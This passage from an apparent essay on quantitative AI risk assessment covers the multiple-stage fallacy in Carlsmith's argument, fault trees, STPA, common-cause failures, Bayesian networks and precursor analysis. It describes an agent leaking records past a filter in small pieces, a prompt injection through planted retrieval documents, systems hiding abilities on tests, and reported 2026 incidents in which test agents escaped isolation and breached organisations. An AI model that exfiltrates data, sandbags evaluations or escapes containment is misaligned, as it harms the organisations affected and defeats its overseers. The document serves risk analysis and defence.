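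$$\frac{0.9^3 + 0.1^3}{2} = 0.365.$$

If the first step fails, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the probability of failure rises to 0.82 at the second step and, after two failures, to 0.89 at the third. The probability that all three steps fail is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365. Using 0.5 for every step would give 0.125, about a third of the correct figure, even though 0.5 is the right probability for each step considered by itself.

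Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He writes that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about one half, so the result for $n$ steps is about 1 in $2^n$. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided up the argument. Soares's own quick guesses for the premises gave 77% with a three-premise version and 69% with Carlsmith's six, and he thinks the real risk is higher than either.

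If such a bias made each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities 0.1 too low, correcting it would raise the result from 5% to about 12%. (The sixth is already 95%, so it stays the same.) The first premise has no earlier step to condition on, so the bias may not affect it, but leaving it at 65% still gives about 10%. Adding 0.1 to any one of the five gives at most 6.4%, so the large change comes from small errors that all point the same way. If the same five probabilities were each 0.1 too high instead, the corrected result would be 1.8%.

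A bias of this size can't explain most of the gap between the two men's estimates. For six equally likely steps to have a joint probability of 77%, each would need a probability of about 96%. Soares agrees that the gap reflects a real disagreement about AI, and their figures for each premise help show where they disagree. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, assessed the same premises.

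| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 1% |

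Carlsmith and Soares differ most on the third and fifth premises. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity is unlikely to get a trillion-dollar warning. He also doubts that a warning would help. He argues that Covid-19 cost $10 trillion and was a warning about pandemics, yet he still didn't expect governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies by pointing to how societies reacted to far smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But he has some sympathy with Soares's first point, and had been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise because of it.

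The superforecasters, who put the overall risk at 1%, gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to his first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but expected people to cope with them much better. Their six probabilities multiply to only about 0.2%. The two figures can be consistent, because a group's typical answers to separate questions can come from different members, but the gap is a reason not to multiply a group's combined figures and present the product as the group's opinion.

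### Why break a claim down at all

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which involves freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answers that he made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and could find only one serious route to revival. He grants that it is hard to imagine how much a run of surprising successes would change one's mind. His first version also had so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, a problem he later corrected.

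He still thinks the method is good. Working through the steps helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go better than they do. He writes that businesses also routinely use the method to estimate what share of people will complete every step to a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Their success is less reassuring for AI, because a business can count the customers it loses at each step and correct its estimates, while no such data exist for a premise like Carlsmith's fourth.

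The opposite mistake is to treat a claim with many parts as a single claim. A vivid story can be more persuasive than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less probable. Carlsmith's example, in his replies to Soares, is a prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Judging that story as a single event, without noticing how many separate things it requires, would be a serious error. Carlsmith made the same point in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he rejected giving up decomposition altogether. He has a similar doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

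Carlsmith thinks the number of steps should match the number of separate things the claim requires. A factor that affects several steps should be a premise itself. In the example with the institutions, the analyst would first split the tree into branches for competent and incompetent institutions, then estimate the three failures on each branch. Carlsmith finds it harder to name such a factor for AI, because how easy it is to make AI safe seems to him largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well societies respond.

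Carlsmith also tried a shorter chain with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that are attractive to deploy (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, slightly below his six-premise figure. If the multiple-stage fallacy had lowered the six-premise figure, we would expect the shorter chain to give a higher one. This is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

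*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's objection, in which a long list of alternative routes to catastrophe makes it look too likely. If six independent routes each have a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 47%. If someone chose 10% only out of politeness and the right figure for each was 2%, the chance should have been 11%.

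Soares suggests writing the hopeful case as a chain as well. Suppose that to survive until 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which aren't Soares's own estimates, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. This is correct, but his own chain has the same weakness, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of its six premises are false. Someone who finds both chains plausible has assigned 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, but hasn't assigned the other 72.5% to either.

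*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also argues that the framing lowers people's estimates. The question is whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but Eli thinks it would be better to ask whether humanity reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Humanity could get to 2070 unharmed without having reached that state. Carlsmith says a later date would raise his estimates.

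### A race between safety and catastrophe

An event tree puts events in order but doesn't show how long each one takes. These durations matter if researchers might find a way to make AI safe while others are building dangerous AI.

A modeller with a background in health economics rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as a race between three outcomes. The first is a catastrophe caused by AI outside human control, which can happen only after the steps in Carlsmith's argument. The second is a solution to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, that is complete enough to remove the risk. The third is any other catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic, a lasting totalitarian government or the deliberate misuse of AI. The model draws the time each step takes from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk, simulates the race thousands of times, and counts how often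 each outcome comes first.

The survey's figures gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI without the race and 6.7% with it. The modeller used the same probabilities for Carlsmith's steps in both versions, so the difference came from the structure of the model. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. The race still lowered the risk because it gave some weight to the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution first. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halved the risk.

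The 9.8% and Carlsmith's 5% come from different people, so the first is not a revision of the second. The 9.8% also assumes that someone invents AI before 2070, which Carlsmith's first premise leaves open. Not all of the missing risk turned into safety, because in some runs another catastrophe happened first. The modeller also concedes that a single discovery which reduces the risk to zero is probably an unrealistic model of how alignment will go.

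Progress in safety research may also be counted twice. When Carlsmith gave his third premise only 40%, he was already allowing for that progress, since "50 years is a long time". If the survey respondents made the same allowance in their answers about the steps, the race includes it a second time, and 6.7% is too low.

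## Missing events and failures with a common cause

Even perfect estimates of Carlsmith's six probabilities would leave out the risk of a catastrophe that came about some other way. If an analyst treats linked failures as independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer even when each one is correct. Both errors lie in the structure of the model, so better data on its existing inputs can't correct them.

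### Routes nobody thought of

In the fault tree for the company's AI agent, the probability that the customer database reaches an outside server within a year came to 0.012. Suppose the analyst overlooked that the agent could send the records to an outside translation service it uses in its ordinary work, in pieces too small for the filter to block. If the probability of this is 0.02, the true figure is $1 - 0.988 \times 0.98$, or about 0.032, nearly three times the calculated one. Measuring the failure rates of the monitor and the filter more precisely would not correct this error.

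This is why a fault tree's total tends to be a lower bound. The total can still be too high if the analyst overestimated the listed probabilities or left out something that would have stopped the accident. Under the "no miracles" rule, analysts deliberately leave out lucky interruptions.

An analysis that omits the translation route can still guide some decisions. Removing the password from the file lowers the probability by about 0.01 whether or not that route exists, so the company's estimate of the benefit is still roughly right. But the company will think the remaining risk is 0.002 when it is 0.022. It will also undervalue a broad safeguard, such as giving the agent access to fewer records, which would help on routes that nobody has listed.

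Reactor engineers also overlook some possible failures. But a reactor does one job, and its designers have drawings of its parts. As Jackson and colleagues observe, this helps them specify its failures in advance. A general-purpose AI system may write code for a bank and also answer a virologist's questions. Because nobody has a full list of its uses, any list of its initiating events is incomplete too.

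Opponents, unlike leaking pipes, also adapt to fixes. A thief who finds one way in blocked looks for another, and an AI agent pursuing a goal might do the same. If the agent turned to the translation service because it could no longer find a password, removing the password would lower the risk by less than 0.01.

Finally, the system itself changes. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. Developers retrain their systems and release new versions. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove it is absent. A tree that was complete when it was drawn may lack a branch months later, even if nobody has changed the safeguards.

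### Giving the unknown a branch

The simplest remedy is to add an "other" node like those in Barrett and Baum's tree. The company might estimate the node's probability from past incidents. If 17 of its last 20 small leaks followed routes on the tree, the listed routes may account for about 85% of the risk, and the corrected total would be 0.012 divided by 0.85, or about 0.014. This assumes large leaks happen in the same ways as small ones. In this example the assumption would be badly wrong, since the true figure is 0.032.

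There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, so the number is a guess, but including it at least shows readers how much of the total depends on guesswork. Small guesses can add up to a large probability, as Kaufman found with his cryonics estimate. Ten independent "other" nodes under OR gates, each with a probability of 0.05, give a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

An "other" node also doesn't identify any specific failure that a company could build a safeguard against or fund research into, so it is worth trying to find out what the node contains.

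### Searching from the system's abilities

Wisakanto and her colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, offer a method for this search. Assessors often start from well-known scenarios. In this framework they work through a catalogue of the system's characteristics instead, in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities
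- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet
- impact domains, the parts of individual life, society and the biosphere where harm could occur

The catalogue narrows over five levels, from these categories to individual hazards. The hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add those that fit the system they are assessing. For each characteristic, they consider what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm the system might do by failing at a task or by succeeding at something nobody wanted. The two can combine, as when a system is good at carrying out plans but poor at noticing their side effects.

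Assessors can then consider the characteristics in pairs. Forty characteristics would make 780 pairs, which is a lot of work but possible. For groups of three, of which there would be 9,880, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend considering particular known or imagined threats rather than going through every group.

The next step is to trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. One of their examples is a system that answers questions from a store of documents. Working forwards, an assessor notices that the system accepts documents from outside. Someone could plant one with hidden instructions, and the system might later retrieve it during a routine query and forward private data to a stranger. Working backwards from the privacy breach, the assessor asks what could make the system send data to a stranger. The answer may be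 the planted document or something the forward search missed.

Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, rather than giving exact probabilities. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. A fixed table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card gives the highest risk level in each group of characteristics, so a long list of mild scenarios can't dilute a severe one. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands.

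This guards against one kind of underestimate but allows another, because the highest level among the scenarios can be lower than their combined level. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 50 chance of causing the same harm, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them causes it. That chance falls in the top likelihood band, although no single scenario does. The framework also produces a grid that counts the scenarios in each band, and a careful reader could spot the problem there.

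Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible when the main worry is missing a hazard. They accept that their method can't fully deal with risks that nobody is aware of or understands. In 2025 their workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they had not published case studies, so it is still unclear how many hazards it finds that other methods miss.

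### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more fundamentally to treating accidents as chains of failures. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The sensors in its landing legs probably sent a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which the software treated as a touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still descending. Engineers knew that such signals could occur. No part had broken, and the software did what its designers had specified.

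Leveson also argues that the choice of first event in a chain is arbitrary, because something always came before it. She argues too that chains are bad at representing slow change, such as an organisation gradually ceasing to check things. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies this argument to AI. If people lose control gradually, an event tree may have no triggering event to start from.

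Her alternative, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then maps who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and finally works out why a controller might give them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) points out that a control loop can produce an unsafe action even when every component works properly.

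*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four ways a control action can be unsafe. Here they are for one action in the company's system, the monitor halting the agent.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The monitor lets the transfer continue |
| It happens and does harm | The monitor halts the agent halfway through a repair, leaving the database open |
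| It happens at the wrong time | The monitor halts the agent after the records have gone |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The agent restarts before anyone has found out what it was doing |

The company's fault tree contains only the first case. In the third case, the monitor may classify the transfer correctly, but too late if it reviews the agent's actions every 30 minutes and the transfer takes two minutes.

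Risk analysts have a good reply to part of this, because fault trees are not limited to broken parts. The handbook by Vesely and colleagues distinguishes a failure from a fault, and its example of a fault is a relay that closes at the wrong moment because it received the wrong signal. The relay works, but its closing still belongs on the tree. The company's analyst could likewise add "the halt comes too late" as a basic event. Analysts can also point out that STPA produces no probabilities, so the company can't use it to decide whether to deal with the late halt or the password first.

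I find the reply convincing about what a fault tree can contain, but less so about what an analyst will think to put in it. The four questions lead directly to the late halt, whereas someone listing the ways a monitor can fail might never reach it. The reply also barely answers the point about gradual change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that nobody can supply probabilities for loss of control. Past cases are lacking, there is no accepted way to break loss of control into steps, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are immature. Cyberattacks are different because defenders have catalogued the steps that attackers take.

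The same paper applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, reconstructed from public documents. An analysis of published safety frameworks and laws raised about 50 questions about completeness and consistency. The documents named nobody to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting the agent. They named someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The other analyses found that delays could make a sound intervention useless and that everyday working habits could gradually make safeguards less independent.

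These are gaps in the public record, and companies may have filled them internally. The paper also acknowledges that other analysts would plausibly draw the control structure differently and find different hazards. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Neither result shows that STPA would do better than a careful fault tree for the same system. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, outside frontier AI, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is more encouraging, although the judgement about prevented incidents was made in hindsight.

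### Barriers that fail together

The benefit of having several barriers depends on how independently they fail. Suppose the company adds a third safeguard, and each of the three fails with probability 0.1 when the agent attempts a transfer. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason. The password was such a cause, and because the analyst knew about it, it could go into the tree as a basic event. But there may be shared causes that nobody can name. To allow for them, nuclear engineers developed the *beta-factor model* in the 1970s. It divides each barrier's failure probability $q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from a shared cause that defeats every barrier at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to that barrier:

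$$q = \beta q + (1-\beta)q.$$

All $n$ barriers fail if the shared cause occurs or if each one fails for its own reasons. The first has probability $\beta q$ and the second $[(1-\beta)q]^n$. Adding them, with the rare-event approximation, gives

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + [(1-\beta)q]^n.$$

If a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, then $\beta q = 0.01$ and $(1-\beta)q = 0.09$. The three barriers fail together with probability $0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107$. That is more than ten times the probability for independent barriers, even though each barrier is as reliable as before.

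| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 0.01 however many barriers the company adds, so a fourth barrier of the same kind would barely reduce it. A fourth barrier that the shared cause doesn't affect would cut it from 0.011 to 0.0011, even if that barrier also failed one time in ten. Halving the failures specific to each existing barrier would lower the probability only to about 0.010, while halving the shared failures would lower it to about 0.006.

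AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. A company might train several of them by the same method, so that they all have the same blind spot. Several checks that look separate on a diagram might rely on one monitoring model. The same team may have written all the rules, or tuned every safeguard on the same set of test cases. One tired person may be reviewing the alerts from all of them. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar problem among organisations, where a bias spreads because many of them adopt similar models. They list better ways to model correlated failures across AI systems as a crucial need.

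The company has no long record of failures for estimating $\beta$, but it can run tests. If it stages 1,000 attempts against all three safeguards and each safeguard fails in 100 of them, about one attempt should defeat all three if the failures are independent, compared with about 11 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A test of this size could distinguish these cases, but only for shared causes that the staged attempts happen to trigger.

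The model is crude because its shared cause defeats either every barrier or none. More detailed versions have separate parameters for causes that defeat only some of them. The model describes barriers failing together and does not cover the separate problem of an analyst estimating all their failure probabilities too high or all too low.

### Drawing the dependence

A *Bayesian network* is a more flexible way to represent shared causes. It consists of *nodes*, which are uncertain quantities, and arrows from each node, the *parent*, to the nodes it directly influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product

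$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

The analyst draws a node for the shared cause and an arrow from it to each of the three safeguards. The shared cause has a probability of 0.01. If it occurs, all three safeguards fail. Otherwise, each fails with probability 0.091, which keeps each safeguard's overall probability of failure at 0.1. The probability that all three fail is again about 0.011.

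Analysts can also use the network to reason from failures back to their causes. Once one safeguard has failed, the probability that the shared cause is present rises from 1% to 10%, and the next safeguard's chance of failing rises from 0.1 to 0.18. After two failures, the third safeguard fails with probability 0.59. An event tree needs these conditional failure probabilities on its branches.

An analyst can rewrite any fault tree as a Bayesian network by giving each gate a table of zeros and ones. The network can also contain causes that make an event more likely without guaranteeing it.

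In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to decide when the cyber risk from an AI system has become intolerable. They criticise AI companies' own thresholds for depending on yes-or-no judgements about what a system can do. They sketch an example network for phishing, the use of messages to trick people into giving up information or opening something harmful. Its nodes include how well AI writes and how well filters stop malicious emails, and its outcome is whether an employee opens one.

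Invented numbers show why the arrows matter. Let there be an even chance that attackers have an AI system that writes very convincing emails. If they do, the filter misses 20% of their emails and employees open half of those that arrive. If they don't, the figures are 5% and 10%. The chance that an employee opens a given malicious email is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0525.$$

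An analyst who ignored the shared cause would multiply the average miss rate of 12.5% by the average opening rate of 30% and get 0.0375, which is too low by more than a quarter. The network is also easy to update. If a new evaluation raised the chance that attackers have such a system from 50% to 90%, the network's estimate would rise to about 0.09.

The drawback is the size of the probability tables. A node with $n$ parents that are each either true or false needs $2^n$ probabilities, one for every combination. Three parents require 8, and ten require 1,024, far more than anyone could reasonably ask an expert to estimate. Nodes with more states need even larger tables. In Jackson and colleagues' illustration, the increase in phishing attacks has four possible states. If it had three parents with four states each, its table would need 192 numbers.

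Analysts can avoid much of this by assuming that each parent produces the effect independently of the others (*noisy-OR*). An effect with ten parents then requires only ten probabilities, plus one for causes outside the network. But this brings back an assumption of independence, which fails when two causes are dangerous only in combination.

A Bayesian network can't represent a feedback loop directly. Filter makers retrain their filters on the latest phishing emails, and attackers change their emails to get past the retrained filters. With arrows in both directions, each node's table would depend on the state of the other, and the product above would no longer define the probabilities properly. Analysts usually solve this by giving each node a date, so that the filters in January influence the emails in February, which influence the filters in March. A monthly model of these two quantities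 over a year has 24 nodes instead of two, and the analyst has to estimate how quickly each side adapts. STPA diagrams show such loops directly, but without probabilities.

A Bayesian network can also leave out important variables. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking for missing ones, and they stress that the structure needs continued review as well as the numbers. They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees partly because networks can still give meaningful results when data are scarce. This is true in that a network can be calculated from experts' guesses, but so can a fault tree. They expect filling in the nodes to be the most laborious part of the work. Even for phishing, where the evidence is unusually good, they find no standard method for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities.

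## Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in the company's trees so far have been invented. To replace them, an analyst can count past events, run tests or ask experts. Most models of AI risk need all three, because a method that works for one branch often provides no useful information about another.

### Counting what has happened

Counting works for things that happen often. If agents start copying customer records about twice a year, the company will have ten or so cases after five years, enough for a rough frequency. The leak itself is harder. If leaks come at a constant rate of $f$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-fT}$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

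$$e^{-fT} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad f \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Five years without a leak therefore give an upper bound of about 0.6 leaks a year, or one every 20 months. To show the same way that leaks happen less than once in 10,000 years, the company would need 30,000 years without a leak.

An analyst who wants a single estimate has to combine the record of no leaks with a starting belief about the leak rate. Two standard starting beliefs, both meant to express ignorance, give 0.1 and 0.2 leaks a year for the same five years. The difference comes from the choice of starting belief, not from evidence about agents or databases.

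Companies can pool their records. If a thousand of them each went five years without a leak, the bound would fall to 0.0006 a year per company, provided they use similar agents and would all report any leak. Nobody can do this for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

A count also leaves out kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They divide catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history alone gives the last two groups a probability of zero.

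Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. There is a precedent for estimating the harm. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. An insurer can make a respectable estimate because it can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. It has no such records for how likely the attack is. The case for asking underwriters to estimate likelihood as well rests on a mathematical model in which regular speculation improves on using history alone, given reasonable assumptions about its cost. The model doesn't show that underwriters' probabilities would be accurate.

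### Near misses

A *precursor* is an event that completes part of an accident sequence without the accident following. Precursors are more common than accidents, so analysts have more of them to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed them at reactors since 1979. Its analysts take the plant's existing event trees and fault trees, set the probability of each failure that occurred to one, and recalculate the chance of core damage. Barriers that worked keep their ordinary failure probabilities, because they might have failed. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if the recalculated chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

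In the company's event tree, the monitor misses the copying with probability 0.2, and the filter then fails with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent copies some records, the monitor misses it, and the filter keeps the records inside. The analyst sets the copying and the monitor's failure to "occurred", which leaves a 0.1 chance that the records would have leaked. The analyst also has to consider whether the cause of the monitor's failure weakened the filter. If the agent had encrypted the records, as in the earlier example, the chance of a leak was 0.4.

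This gives a much better estimate of the leak rate than waiting for leaks. Two such near misses in five years, each with a 0.1 chance of becoming a leak, give an estimate of 0.04 leaks a year. The 95% upper bound falls from 0.6 to about 0.13 leaks a year, if the company knows how often the filter fails.

The analyst shouldn't add up the remaining chances for every incident, though. Say that agents copied records ten times in those five years, and that the monitor stopped eight attempts and the filter two. Each of the eight scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, because the monitor might have missed it, and each of the two scores 0.1. The sum is 0.36, but the tree predicts only 0.2 leaks in five years. The sum is too high because it counts the monitor's two failures in full while still assigning a 0.2 chance of failure to each of its eight successes.

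### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

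These look like precursors. In OpenAI's case, the barrier that should have kept the agents inside the test failed. Detection was slow. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Containment then worked. An analyst using a fault tree with permanent loss of control as its top event could mark the barrier failure as having occurred and treat detection as having come too late.

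To calculate the remaining chance of the top event, the analyst next needs the probabilities that agents at large would resist being shut down, that they would have somewhere else to run, and that nobody would stop them in time. Nobody has rates for these events comparable to the failure rate a reactor analyst can look up for a backup pump.

The incidents might still show how often agents under test escape, but only if someone knows how many tests could have ended that way. Five breaches in 10,000 test runs would be one in 2,000, while five in a million would be one in 200,000. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to count. The agents were in contact with each other, so the attack may be closer to one event than to 700, and dividing 700 by 1,200 to get 58% may not show how often agents attack when they can.

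The number of known breaches also depends on whether companies report them. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack, and Anthropic chose to publish its breaches. Unless all developers report by the same definition, a rise in reports could mean more breaches or more candour. The results also may not carry over to agents doing office work, because developers had set these agents hacking tasks and, in Anthropic's case, had set up the tests wrongly.

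Jackson and colleagues list similar problems with incident data generally. Reports often record an incident but not which tools or abilities the AI system used, and it is hard to tell how much of an attack was the AI's work rather than a person's. Estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers use AI more routinely, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

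### What a trial can supply

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the experimenter knows how many people took part and under what conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the others with only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

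With groups of nearly equal size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard approximation then gives a range for the effect of language models on the completion rate, from cutting it to just over a fifth to nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues later drew more information from the data by pooling the separate tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

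This estimate is a good input for one branch. If novices without AI succeed at some comparable step 30% of the time, the analyst can enter 42% for novices with AI, with a range from 22% to 79%. For novices using models from mid-2025, the trial makes a tenfold effect on such a task very unlikely but is consistent with no effect. For a chain of three hard steps, a factor of 1.4 at each step would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The low and high ends of the interval would give factors of 0.4 and 18 for the whole chain.

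An analyst can't learn from the trial how many people would attempt such a thing, whether trained people would gain more than novices, or what effect a newer model would have. Estimating the number of attempts requires a different kind of evidence, and measuring the effect of newer models would require a new trial for each generation.

### From a benchmark score to a branch

AI developers do have one source of data that keeps up with new models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score an AI system. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work out how to turn such scores into inputs for a risk model. They developed the method on cyberattacks and break the yearly harm from one kind of attack into four factors:

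$$\text{harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the one before. The first set of estimates, the *baseline*, assumes that AI gives attackers no real help. These estimates are based on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and an expert reviews every value. The researchers tested one reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false values.

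Next they choose a benchmark for each factor and pick about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve everything up to that task but mostly fails at anything harder, and estimate what the factor would be if a criminal group had that system. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. After a discussion, they estimate again. The estimates form a curve for each factor, so when a new AI system appears, the analyst can score it on the benchmarks and read the inputs off the curves.

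As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The baseline harm is $5 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 120 groups, six attempts each, a 3% success rate and $550,000 per success, the harm rises to about $11.9 million a year. No factor rose by more than half, but together the increases multiplied the harm by about 2.4.

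Anyone can check whether a system solves a task, but the curve also depends on the experts' judgement of what solving it implies for a real attack. Jackson and colleagues also report worries about the scores themselves, since developers may train towards a benchmark and a system may recognise that it is being tested. If AI systems hide abilities or testers fail to draw them out, every input that depends on the scores will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to dominate all the other uncertainties once the model includes it.

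They acknowledge further simplifications. The model has no "other" node for unlisted routes to success, and it doesn't account for the likelihood that more attackers will try as success becomes easier. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they probably underestimate the total where a few attacks cause most of the damage.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks of hacking tasks and models two levels of AI, one that matches the best scores of October 2025 and one that solves the hardest tasks.

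The AI of October 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. The more capable AI raised them further. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

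In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to lower the losses, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might hinder expert attackers. The rest of the apparent reduction is an artefact of the estimators replacing long-tailed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages even where the best guess had hardly moved.

Those estimators were language models. Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, because the work takes each expert weeks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates per expert in each round, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty.

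Not all nine experts used the procedure as intended. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Ideally, experts whose answers are far from everyone else's would also give wider ranges. Some did this consistently, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to how far their answers were from the rest. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

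### Asking experts

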